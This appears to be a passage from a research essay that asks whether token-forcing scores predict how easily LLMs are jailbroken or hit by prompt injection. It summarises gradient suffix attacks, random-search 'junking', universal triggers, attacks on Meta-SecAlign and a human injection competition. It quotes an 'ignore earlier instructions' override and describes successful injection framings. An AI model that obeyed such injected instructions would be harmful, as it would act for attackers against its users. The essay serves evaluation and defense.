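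The usual loss penalizes a suffix if the model opens a harmful answer with a different phrase from the target, or puts two line breaks where the target has one. Yang and colleagues removed both penalties by telling the model in the input how to begin and scoring only the first two tokens. The average success rate rose from 31.5% to 85.2% on Llama 3 8B and from 50.8% to 77.8% on Llama 2 7B, though the Llama 3 baseline varied widely, with a standard deviation of 27.6 points over three runs. When they kept the instruction but scored the whole opening, success on Llama 3 fell to 71.8%. Much of Llama 3's apparent resistance therefore came from requiring exact wording, which a jailbreak doesn't need.

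Loss and jailbreak success do not always improve together during a search. Xiao (2026), in *TACS*, plotted both over 500 steps on Llama 3 8B. In the GCG run, the success rate stayed low for a long stretch, then rose in irregular bursts. After about step 350, the loss kept falling for both GCG and the method of Yang and colleagues, but the success rate hardly moved. Xiao proposes choosing candidates partly by how much room they leave for later improvement, and reports 96.0% success with this rule, even though its loss was not always the lowest.

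These results need checking before anyone relies on them. For searches on Llama 2, Xiao reports eight success rates for the new method, and all eight match, to the decimal, the rates Yang and colleagues had published for theirs. Several sample answers also match. Separate experiments with a random search would rarely agree so closely. The mismatch itself is plausible, because Zou and colleagues had noticed that running GCG for all 500 steps can make a suffix work less well on other models.

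### Transfer between models

Inputs found by searching on an open model sometimes also work on a closed one, which is called transfer. Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes using models from two open families, Vicuna and Guanaco, and counted an attack on a request as successful if at least one of several suffixes worked. Over 388 requests, the success rate was 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 66.0% for PaLM-2, 47.9% for Claude 1, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2. With no attack, none of the five answered more than 8% of the requests.

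Later attempts to transfer suffixes to other models often did worse. When Yang and colleagues searched on Llama 3 8B with an improved version of GCG, the suffixes worked on seven other models only 18.4% of the time on average. The average rose to 50.3% when they stopped requiring exact wording. Xiao reran their method and got 40.4%, still far above GCG.

Most of the gain in transfer came from models with weak safety training. Transfer to Vicuna rose from 17.8% to 88.2%, while transfer to GPT-4 rose only from 5.8% to 13.5% and to Gemma-7B from 0.3% to 10.7%. Exact wording mattered most for models that resist well. Scoring the whole opening instead of two tokens cut transfer to Llama 2 from 21% to 2.5%, but made almost no difference on Qwen2. The same three models (Llama 2, GPT-4 and Gemma) were the most resistant with both methods, so resistance to transferred jailbreaks seems to be partly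 a property of the model, at least when the differences between models are large.

Random targets don't seem to measure that property. Suffixes found on Llama 2 succeeded 5.2% of the time on Llama 3 8B, the lowest rate among the seven target models, and 15.8% of the time on Gemma-7B. In *Claudini*, however, Llama 3 8B was much easier than Gemma-7B to force into random strings. Searching directly on Llama 3 also jailbroke it 85.2% of the time. One possible explanation is that ease of forcing reflects how well a search works with access to the weights, and that attackers without such access face a different obstacle. This is only tentative evidence, since it comes from one pair of models in two separate studies.

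Transfer can also vary widely between models from the same developer. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested prompts that had worked on GPT-4 against Anthropic's models, with up to 100 attempts per request. They got harmful answers from Claude 3 Sonnet on all 50 requests and from Claude 3 Opus on none. But Claude 3 Opus's resistance did not extend to prefilling, an easier attack that Anthropic's interface allowed at the time. With prefilling, it gave harmful answers to all 50 requests.

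### Forcing a harmful opening without the request

The closest test to pure forcing of harmful text leaves the request out of the prompt. Rando and Vaiter (2026), in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, call this "junking". The user's message consists of 100 control tokens with no instruction, and the search looks for tokens that make the model begin with the opening of a harmful answer. They deliberately chose a crude search to find out whether such inputs are easy to reach. It uses no gradients and starts from 100 exclamation marks. It goes through the positions in turn, tries five random replacements at each, and keeps one only if it lowers the loss. Each search could test up to 100,000 inputs.

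The experiments used 50 targets and four 7-billion-parameter models. A judge model graded the replies produced during each attack, and the attack counted as successful if at least one reply got full marks for both harmfulness and relevance to the target.

| Model | Attack success rate | Mean number of inputs tested before success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 52% | 49,182 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 62% | 33,536 |
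| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64% | 38,229 |
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 18,272 |

Aligned models therefore give harmful answers to strings that mean nothing to a human reader, and these strings can be found with even a crude search. The success rates may be somewhat too high, since the judge evaluated many replies per target. The number of inputs varied between targets, with a standard deviation of around 30,000 on every model.

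Rando and Vaiter conclude that junking is harder than an ordinary suffix attack. They didn't run the two side by side, but compared their results with those of Andriushchenko and colleagues, who used a similar random search together with the harmful request and a carefully written prompt. That attack succeeded on all 50 of the same requests on Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral, usually in far fewer steps. The two studies used different judges and scored different parts of the opening, but the gap is large enough that the conclusion is probably right.

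In forcing, 100 meaningless tokens have to convey both the topic and the instruction to answer, but a jailbreaker can just type the request. Part of the difficulty that a forcing score measures is therefore work that real attackers never have to do.

Producing the opening and giving harmful help were closely related here, but not the same. On all four models, the typical final input made the reply begin almost exactly like the target, yet on three of them 36% to 48% of the attacks failed. Rando and Vaiter point out that a model may produce the target opening and then refuse, which is consistent with the evidence on recovery after a forced opening. Gemma was the hardest to force and had the lowest attack success rate, while Mistral was the easiest to force and had the highest. This pattern supports the part of premise 2 that links a forced harmful opening to harm.

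Premise 2, the step from random targets to harmful ones, has less support. *Claudini* also tested models of the same family and size as three of these four. With the best method for each model, Qwen was far easier than Llama 2 to force into random strings. With GCG's original settings, Qwen looked the hardest of the three. Neither result matches the junking test, where the attack succeeded on 32 of 50 targets for Qwen, 31 for Llama 2 and 26 for Gemma. With so few targets, even Gemma's result isn't clearly different from Qwen's. The searches and input lengths also differed too much for this comparison to refute premise 2, but it doesn't support the premise either.

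### What attackers do

Very few people who want to misuse a leading model can run a gradient search on it. *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) notes that white-box methods are often infeasible against proprietary models, and that the jailbreaks people share online mostly wrap the request in an invented scenario. It says these jailbreaks are popular because they work and people can understand them. In 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues used a handwritten template, without any search, to get harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo to all 50 of their requests.

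Attacks spread over several turns of conversation also remain effective, even though recent models have better defenses against optimized suffixes, according to *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026). The paper cites an attack by Russinovich and colleagues that starts with harmless topics, escalates gradually, and succeeds more than 70% of the time. It also cites tests by the company Scale AI in which people kept jailbreaking defended models over several turns. If training has made suffixes less effective without stopping these conversations, a test based on suffixes will overstate how much safer the newer models are.

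An attacker's options also depend on the service around the model. Random search requires the probability the model gave to the desired word, and some services don't reveal it. Andriushchenko and colleagues mention two earlier attacks on OpenAI's models that relied on a setting for adjusting token probabilities. Both stopped working after OpenAI changed the setting. That change could have left the models' weights, and so their forcing ease, the same.

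Input filters widen the gap between forcing and real attacks. A common measure for spotting gibberish is perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. In the junking study, the control inputs had far higher perplexity than normal text, with almost no overlap, so a simple filter could catch them. Yang and colleagues say a perplexity filter can still detect their prompts too. Ordinary sentences are much harder to filter. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a search that generated plausible text got past three of four detectors in more than 90% of cases, and the fourth in 71%. Those detectors were built to catch prompt injection, but jailbreak filters must also distinguish disguised attacks from normal messages.

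Even a success rate measured with realistic attacks can be misleading. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of attacks and defenses, ran the same 16 black-box attacks on closed models and on models with public weights. The closed models gave harmful answers in 26.5% of cases and the open ones in 36.8%. But the attacks turned a safe reply into a harmful one about equally often, in 20.4% and 21.2% of cases. The other harmful answers were to requests that the models would have answered harmfully without an attack. An attack can also make a harmful answer less likely, because the rewritten request confuses the model. Ministral-8B answered 55.2% of the plain requests but only 24.8% after an attack. A model that can't understand a strange prompt will look robust in such a test, as it may in a forcing test.

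Figures for 2026 models show a large improvement in resistance to jailbreaks, though the measures are hard to compare. Franco (2026), in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, ran four families of automated jailbreaks on 7,826 harmful requests and had three judge models vote on each apparent success. Disguising the request in a fixed way hardly ever worked. Attacks that adapted to the model's replies accounted for most of the remaining successes, and the strongest succeeded against Opus 4.8 on about 11% of the requests. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI says the improvement also holds over longer interactions.

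Companies now rely on more than a model's own refusals to prevent misuse. For its Fable 5 model, Anthropic uses classifiers that detect requests about cyberattacks and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8, so an input that forces Fable 5 to write an exploit might get a reply from Opus 4.8 instead. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, and admits that its classifiers still block some harmless uses. These statements don't include a measurement of how easily the models can be forced, so they can't show whether the newer models are also harder to force.

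### Whether white-box search gives a worst case

Defenders of forcing tests have a reasonable reply to all this. A white-box attacker can try every input that a weaker attacker can, and can also use gradients to choose among them. If even this attacker fails, weaker ones should fail too. In symbols, let $S$ be the set of inputs open to the white-box attacker and $W$ the subset that a weaker attacker might use. If $r(u)$ is the probability that input $u$ leads to harmful help, then

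$$\max_{u \in W} r(u) \;\le\; \max_{u \in S} r(u)$$

This inequality is true, but nobody can compute the right-hand side. A search finds some input $\hat{u}$, and $r(\hat{u})$ may be far below the maximum. A person who writes a clever prompt may do better than the search, even though that prompt was also in $S$. The problem is worse if the search minimizes the loss on an exact string, because it then isn't maximizing $r$.

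Nasr and colleagues show that this happens in practice. They attacked 12 published defenses, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. They describe gradient-based attacks as still unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. This compares a single search, guided by a language model rather than gradients, with more than 500 people, but a deployed model also faces many attackers. Gradient-based attacks did nearly as well as the alternative in one jailbreak test, with 96% against 98%.

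A stronger attack might give a safer estimate of the worst case. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared attacks on the input with attacks that change a model's weights or activations. They used 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that had been trained to forget hazardous biology. The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much of this knowledge as the best of five input attacks on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as much as an input attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept private on 60. Che and colleagues stress that input attacks alone give only a lower bound on how badly a model might behave.

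Their results also offer some support for the idea that different attacks measure something in common. Three factors explained 89% of the variation in success across 11 attacks on the 65 models, and the success of attacks on the input vectors, which resemble soft tokens, tended to predict the success of attacks with real text. But all the models were derived from the same original model, and each attack had to work on any question so that nobody could mistake forcing a particular answer for recovering knowledge. For jailbreaks, Che and colleagues tested only nine models. Fine-tuning again usually worked better than the input attacks, but they found no clear evidence that success with tampering predicts success with input attacks in general. It correlated well with the success of one private multi-turn attack.

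A worst-case estimate must also be able to show differences between models. Soft tokens can force long random strings from safety-trained chat models, and a few steps of fine-tuning undid nearly all the unlearning methods that Che and colleagues tested. Such attacks may be good evidence that no model is safe from someone with its weights, but they are little help in judging which model is harder to jailbreak through a chat window.

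Attackers have white-box access to an open model but little reason to use token forcing, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model or remove its refusal direction. Che and colleagues found that tampering took less compute than the best input attacks. Attackers can't run a white-box search on a closed model, so they have to run it on another model and hope the result transfers. A successful search still proves that safety training left a gap, which is useful to a developer, but a failed search doesn't rule out that a patient person could jailbreak the model by asking in plain English.

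## Forcing and prompt injection risk

Prompt injection is closer to token forcing than jailbreaking is. A jailbreaker can use any answer that helps, but someone who hijacks an email assistant usually needs one exact action, such as forwarding the inbox to a certain address, and a single wrong character in that address ruins the attack.

The requested action is also often harmless in itself. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which injected text tells an assistant to mark an email as read. Users ask for this all the time, so safety training gives the model little reason to refuse. But this email is about a contract deadline, which the user then misses.

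Prompt injection resembles forcing, but it differs from a random-target test in two ways. First, many different outputs count as a success, as with a jailbreak, because the model can write anything before and after the attacker's action. A random target has to be matched exactly. Second, the attacker can write the exact address into the injected text, so the model only has to copy it. The difficult part is therefore getting the model to follow the attacker's instructions, rather than finding a control input that conveys the roughly 150 bits of a random target.

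### Training a model to ignore untrusted text

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, trained models to resist prompt injection. They added a message type called "input" to the chat template, alongside the system and user messages. The software around the model puts web pages, documents and other outside text there. The model learns to follow instructions in the user's message and to treat everything in the input message as data.

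They generated the training examples automatically. One example asks for a recipe and gives the dish, an omelette, in the input message. An unrelated question about the origins of yoga follows the name of the dish. The preferred answer $y_w$ is a recipe, and the rejected answer $y_l$ is about yoga. Training reduces the loss

$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

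where $x$ is the whole prompt, $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives those of the original model. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls as the recipe becomes more probable, relative to the original model, and the answer about yoga less probable.

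An earlier version of the method, *SecAlign* (2024), always put the injected instruction at the end of the data. Chen and colleagues found that a model trained this way learns to ignore whichever instruction comes last, even if it is the user's own. On AgentDojo, a test of assistants that use tools, their 70-billion-parameter model completed 15.5% of ordinary tasks when they trained it with this placement, and 84.5% when they put about half of the injections at the start of the data. They also used the original model's own answers as training examples to avoid changing its style.

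The training worked well against fixed attacks. On tasks from AlpacaFarm, a collection of everyday instructions, it lowered the attack success rate on the 70B model from 95.7% to 0.5%. It was much less effective against GCG, a gradient-guided search, which still succeeded in 47.1% of cases on the 70B model, down from 98.1%, and in 20.7% on the 8B model, down from 87.0%. Chen and colleagues say that strong adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defense, can still beat their model.

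This kind of protection depends on where the text appears. The random-target experiments in *Claudini* had no other text in the prompt, so they did not test whether a model can distinguish its user's text from text written by someone else.

### Random-target optimizers against Meta-SecAlign

*Claudini* attacked Meta-SecAlign with optimizers that AI agents had developed on random targets, using Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. Meta-SecAlign is based on newer Llama models, and none of the optimizers had been designed for prompt injection.

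The test used 50 instructions from AlpacaFarm. Each instruction was in the user's message, and the text to work on was in the input message. That text was followed by a plain request to ignore all earlier instructions and print the word "Hacked", and then by a 20-token suffix that the optimizer chose. An attack succeeded if the model printed the word instead of doing the user's task. The budget was $10^{17}$ operations for the 8B model and $10^{18}$ for the 70B model.

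| Search method | Random-target loss on Qwen 2.5 7B | Injection success on Meta-SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Best method by Kimi K2.6 | 0.24 | 100% |
| Claude-designed, version 63 | 0.41 | 100% |
| Best method by GPT-5.5 without the shortcut | 2.10 | 92% |
| Best tuned published method | 2.45 | 82% |
| GPT-5.5 with the repetition shortcut | 0.04 | Below 82% |

The best tuned published method may differ between the two columns. On the 8B model, the best method by Kimi reached 92% and the best by Claude 84%, a difference of four instructions that could easily be chance. On the 70B model, the difference between 100% and 82% is nine instructions, which is unlikely to be chance.

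The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported a success rate of only 56% for the best earlier method on the 70B model, and the conference abstract of *Claudini* still gives that figure. The agents' lead over published methods shrank from 44 percentage points to 18 between versions. Including the results from Chen and colleagues, measured success rates on AlpacaFarm tasks for the 70B model range from 0.5% to 100%, depending on the attack.

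The choice of methods depended partly on the injection results. *Claudini* included version 63 in its table of random-target losses partly because that method did so well on Meta-SecAlign. But version 82, which was chosen only for its performance on random targets, reached 98% in the paper's March version, so this selection doesn't explain the result.

The attacker in this experiment could see the user's instruction and produce a separate suffix for each case, whereas someone who plants text in a web page usually can't do either. Some suffixes might also change when converted to text and back. The 70B model ran with its weights rounded to four bits, which may have affected its resistance. Many of the suffixes contained the target word and readable pieces of instructions, so the search partly reproduced the kind of injection people write by hand.

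The larger model was easier to inject in both studies. In *Claudini*, one search step on the 70B model takes about nine times as much compute as on the 8B model, so the 70B model's tenfold larger compute budget allowed a similar number of steps. These results are consistent with larger models following injected instructions better, but two sizes from one family are weak evidence of a trend.

### Ranking optimizers is not ranking models

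With the shortcut excluded, the optimizers that did best on random targets also did best on injection, so random targets are useful for developing attacks. Premise 2 is a different claim, that models easier to force into random text are also easier to force into harmful or injected text.

The experiment finds that loss on random targets for Qwen and injection success rate against Meta-SecAlign rank the optimizers in much the same order. Premise 2 requires the two measures to rank models in the same order when the optimizer is held fixed. *Claudini* cannot test this, because it reports random-target losses for five models and injection success rates for two others.

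The shortcut, which starts the search from the target itself, had the lowest loss of all on random targets but did worse than tuned published methods on injection. One likely reason is that the injected request already named the target word, so adding it to the suffix barely helped. A low loss on random targets therefore doesn't always predict good injection results, even for optimizers.

Comparing Meta-SecAlign with the Llama models it was trained from would be a fairer test of premise 2, because the two versions have almost the same vocabulary but differ greatly in their vulnerability to injection. If both were equally easy to force into random text from the user's message, the random-target score would not reflect any of the training's effect. That seems the most likely result, since the training teaches the model not to follow instructions in one message type and does not target the user's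 message, but none of these studies ran the comparison.

### Triggers that work in any context

An attacker who doesn't know the user's request needs an injection that works in many contexts. *Universal and Context-Independent Triggers for Precise Control of LLM Outputs* (Liang, Li and Yu, 2024) looks for one using a variant of GCG. The attacker writes the desired output in plain text between two fixed strings of tokens, called triggers. The search optimizes the triggers over thousands of prompts and outputs at once, so that the model copies whatever is between them.

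On 800 new cases, the triggers made Qwen 2 7B produce exactly the desired output 67.8% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B 54.1%. A handwritten request to ignore other instructions and output the text worked about 12% of the time on both models. Exact matches were more common when the triggers came later in the user's text, increasing by about 10 percentage points near the end. Even at the start, the triggers worked better than the handwritten request. Half of the cases required JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. Exact control matters most in these cases because the attack fails if a program rejects malformed output, as it may.

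In effect, this attack is the repetition shortcut that *Claudini* excluded. It would be very useful to an injection attacker because one compute-intensive search produces a trigger that anyone can reuse with a different output, without access to the model's weights. A forcing test that bans copying therefore misses a behavior that real injections exploit, but a test that allows it also counts ordinary obedience to the user as a weakness. A more informative test would measure how often a model copies a text because a third party's document tells it to, when its user has asked for something else.

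The scoring rule affected which model looked more vulnerable. Qwen was easier to control when the output had to match exactly. When small differences and extra text at the end were allowed, the attack succeeded on plain-text outputs 82.2% of the time for Llama and 73.9% for Qwen. Either rule can be reasonable. A program that reads the first valid JSON object and ignores the rest will accept extra text after it, but a program that needs the whole output to be valid may not.

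The triggers transferred unevenly to related models. Those found on Qwen 2 7B gave exact matches 48.8% of the time on Qwen 2.5 7B but only 12.9% on Qwen 2 72B. Those found on Llama 3.1 8B gave exact matches 22.4% of the time on the 70B version, or 56.7% if the model could continue after the desired output. These models are now old, and Liang and colleagues did not test a model trained to resist injection.

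### Injections in readable text

Meta-SecAlign is also vulnerable to attacks that don't use gradients. Nasr and colleagues attacked it on AgentDojo using a search in which a language model suggests changes to the injected text and keeps what works. It succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 2% for the benchmark's fixed attacks. The same method succeeded more than 95% of the time against two defenses that mark or repeat the trusted text in the prompt. One successful injection presented the harmful action as a step the assistant had to complete before doing the user's task.

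White-box forcing and readable attacks thus both break Meta-SecAlign. This can't show whether forcing ranks models correctly, because success rates close to 100% leave no room for differences. Nasr and colleagues also caution against comparing their figures across defenses, since they mostly kept each defense's original test.

The competition run by Dziemian and colleagues shows that people can make a model take a specific action without access to its weights. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The participants controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a comment in a code file. They could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to cause. In 39 of the 41 scenarios, a program checked whether the assistant had taken that action, much like the exact-match test in token forcing.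 Usually the assistant's final reply also had to hide the attack from the user, and another model judged whether it did.

Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are lower than the rate of harmful actions because an attack counted as a success only if the model also hid it. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply hid this in roughly half of those cases. Despite these low rates per attempt, participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini in all of them.

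Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because real attackers usually know less about the conversation. But the rates average over every attempt, including early experiments and those by beginners. An attacker who starts with a proven injection could do much better. When the organizers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, 53% worked on Qwen3 VL and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. One template, which told the assistant it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes.

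The reruns also suggest that resistance to injection is partly a property of the model. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while no attack that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5. Transfer would not be so one-sided if the models' weaknesses were unrelated. General ability predicted resistance poorly. The correlation between a model's score on a difficult science test and its attack success rate was only −0.31, which could be chance with 13 models.

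Automated attackers can also test finished models. Dziemian and colleagues cite an evaluation in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 (a report on the model's safety tests) that used a learned attacker called Shade. These tests measure whether the whole attack succeeds, so they are closer to the competition than to a token-forcing loss.

### Do the tests rank models alike?

No model has both a published random-target score from *Claudini* and a result in the competition. Even the injection tests give conflicting results, as the attack success rates reported by Chen and colleagues show. SEP tests whether a model follows an extra instruction hidden in its data, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an assistant takes an action for the attacker.

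| Model | SEP | InjecAgent | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 22.7% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5 | 52.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.6% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 4.0% | 0.5% | 1.9% |

GPT-5 was more vulnerable than GPT-4o on SEP but far less vulnerable on the two tests of actions. This may be because its developer trained it mainly to resist harmful actions, and answering a harmless extra question in a document does little damage. The commercial models may also have other defenses around them, so the results don't necessarily reflect the models alone.

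A random target is more like a SEP instruction than a harmful action, since the requested text is harmless. A random-target test could therefore rank GPT-5 as more vulnerable than GPT-4o, even though GPT-5 is much safer as an assistant. Nobody appears to have tested this. But since the injection tests rank models differently from one another, one forcing score cannot match all of them.

A low attack success rate can also reflect a model's inability to carry out injected instructions rather than resistance to them. Before training against injection, both Qwen3 4B and Qwen3.6 27B followed at least one injected instruction in every AlpacaFarm case, where printing a word is enough. On AgentDojo, which requires more complicated actions, the success rate was 3.4% for the smaller model and 26.7% for the larger one, presumably because the smaller model often failed to complete them. A test with a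 one-word target would miss this difference, and small models will lose this protection as they become more capable.

How robust Meta-SecAlign appears also depends on the test. *Claudini* describes it as robust and cites the competition as evidence, but Dziemian and colleagues describe the competition's open-weight models, which included Meta-SecAlign, as generally less robust. Their collection contains 217 successful attacks on Meta-SecAlign. They selected at most nine per scenario, so participants must have broken the model in at least 25 scenarios. Training against injection clearly helped on fixed tests, but it did not make the model hard for people to attack.

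### What the surrounding system allows

A successful injection can do very little harm or a great deal, depending on the application. Liang and colleagues distinguish three types of application, and the same model, with the same forcing score, could be used in all of them. A translation tool that only shows text to its user can mislead that user. A fixed workflow that passes the model's output to a database can lose or leak data. An agent that chooses its own actions may let an attacker use any tool it can reach.

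A rough way to write the expected harm from one attempt is

$$\text{expected harm} = p_{\text{read}} \times p_{\text{follow}} \times p_{\text{allowed}} \times D$$

Here $p_{\text{read}}$ is the chance that the model reads the attacker's text, $p_{\text{follow}}$ the chance that it then tries to carry out the instruction, $p_{\text{allowed}}$ the chance that the system lets the action through, and $D$ the damage. A forcing test can provide evidence only about $p_{\text{follow}}$. Suppose one assistant follows half of all injected instructions to send money, but a person rejects 99% of the resulting payments. A second assistant follows only 2% of them, which makes it 25 times harder to inject, but it can pay without approval. With the other terms equal, the second assistant is four times as dangerous.

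A model may start following an injected instruction without completing the attack, even when there is no approval step. Chen and colleagues found that on WASP, a test of assistants that browse the web, the undefended Llama 3.3 70B began to follow the attacker in 20.2% of cases but achieved the attacker's goal in only 2.4%. Limited ability may explain the unfinished attacks, and a more capable assistant could complete more of them.

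Defenses that rely on another model's judgement can fail in the same way as the model they protect. Nasr and colleagues tested MELON, which runs the assistant a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. MELON raises an alarm if the assistant takes the same actions again, because the outside text probably caused them. A search for injections that used no information about MELON still succeeded 76% of the time. When given full details of MELON, the search found injections that made the assistant behave differently on the second run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

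Restrictions in ordinary software work even if the model doesn't recognize an attack. A program can forbid payments to new accounts, or fix the sequence of actions before the model reads any outside text, so that the text can supply information but not add a step. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that limit what agents can do and keep untrusted text from determining which actions they take. In control theory terms, the model's reachable set stays the same, but fewer of its outputs have any effect, so the risk could fall sharply even if the model remains just as easy to force.

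Such limits make an assistant less useful, because one that must ask before every action saves its user little time. They also can't stop an attacker from misusing an action that the user needs. An assistant that sorts email must be able to mark messages as read, so an injection can still hide the contract deadline by getting the assistant to mark that message as read.
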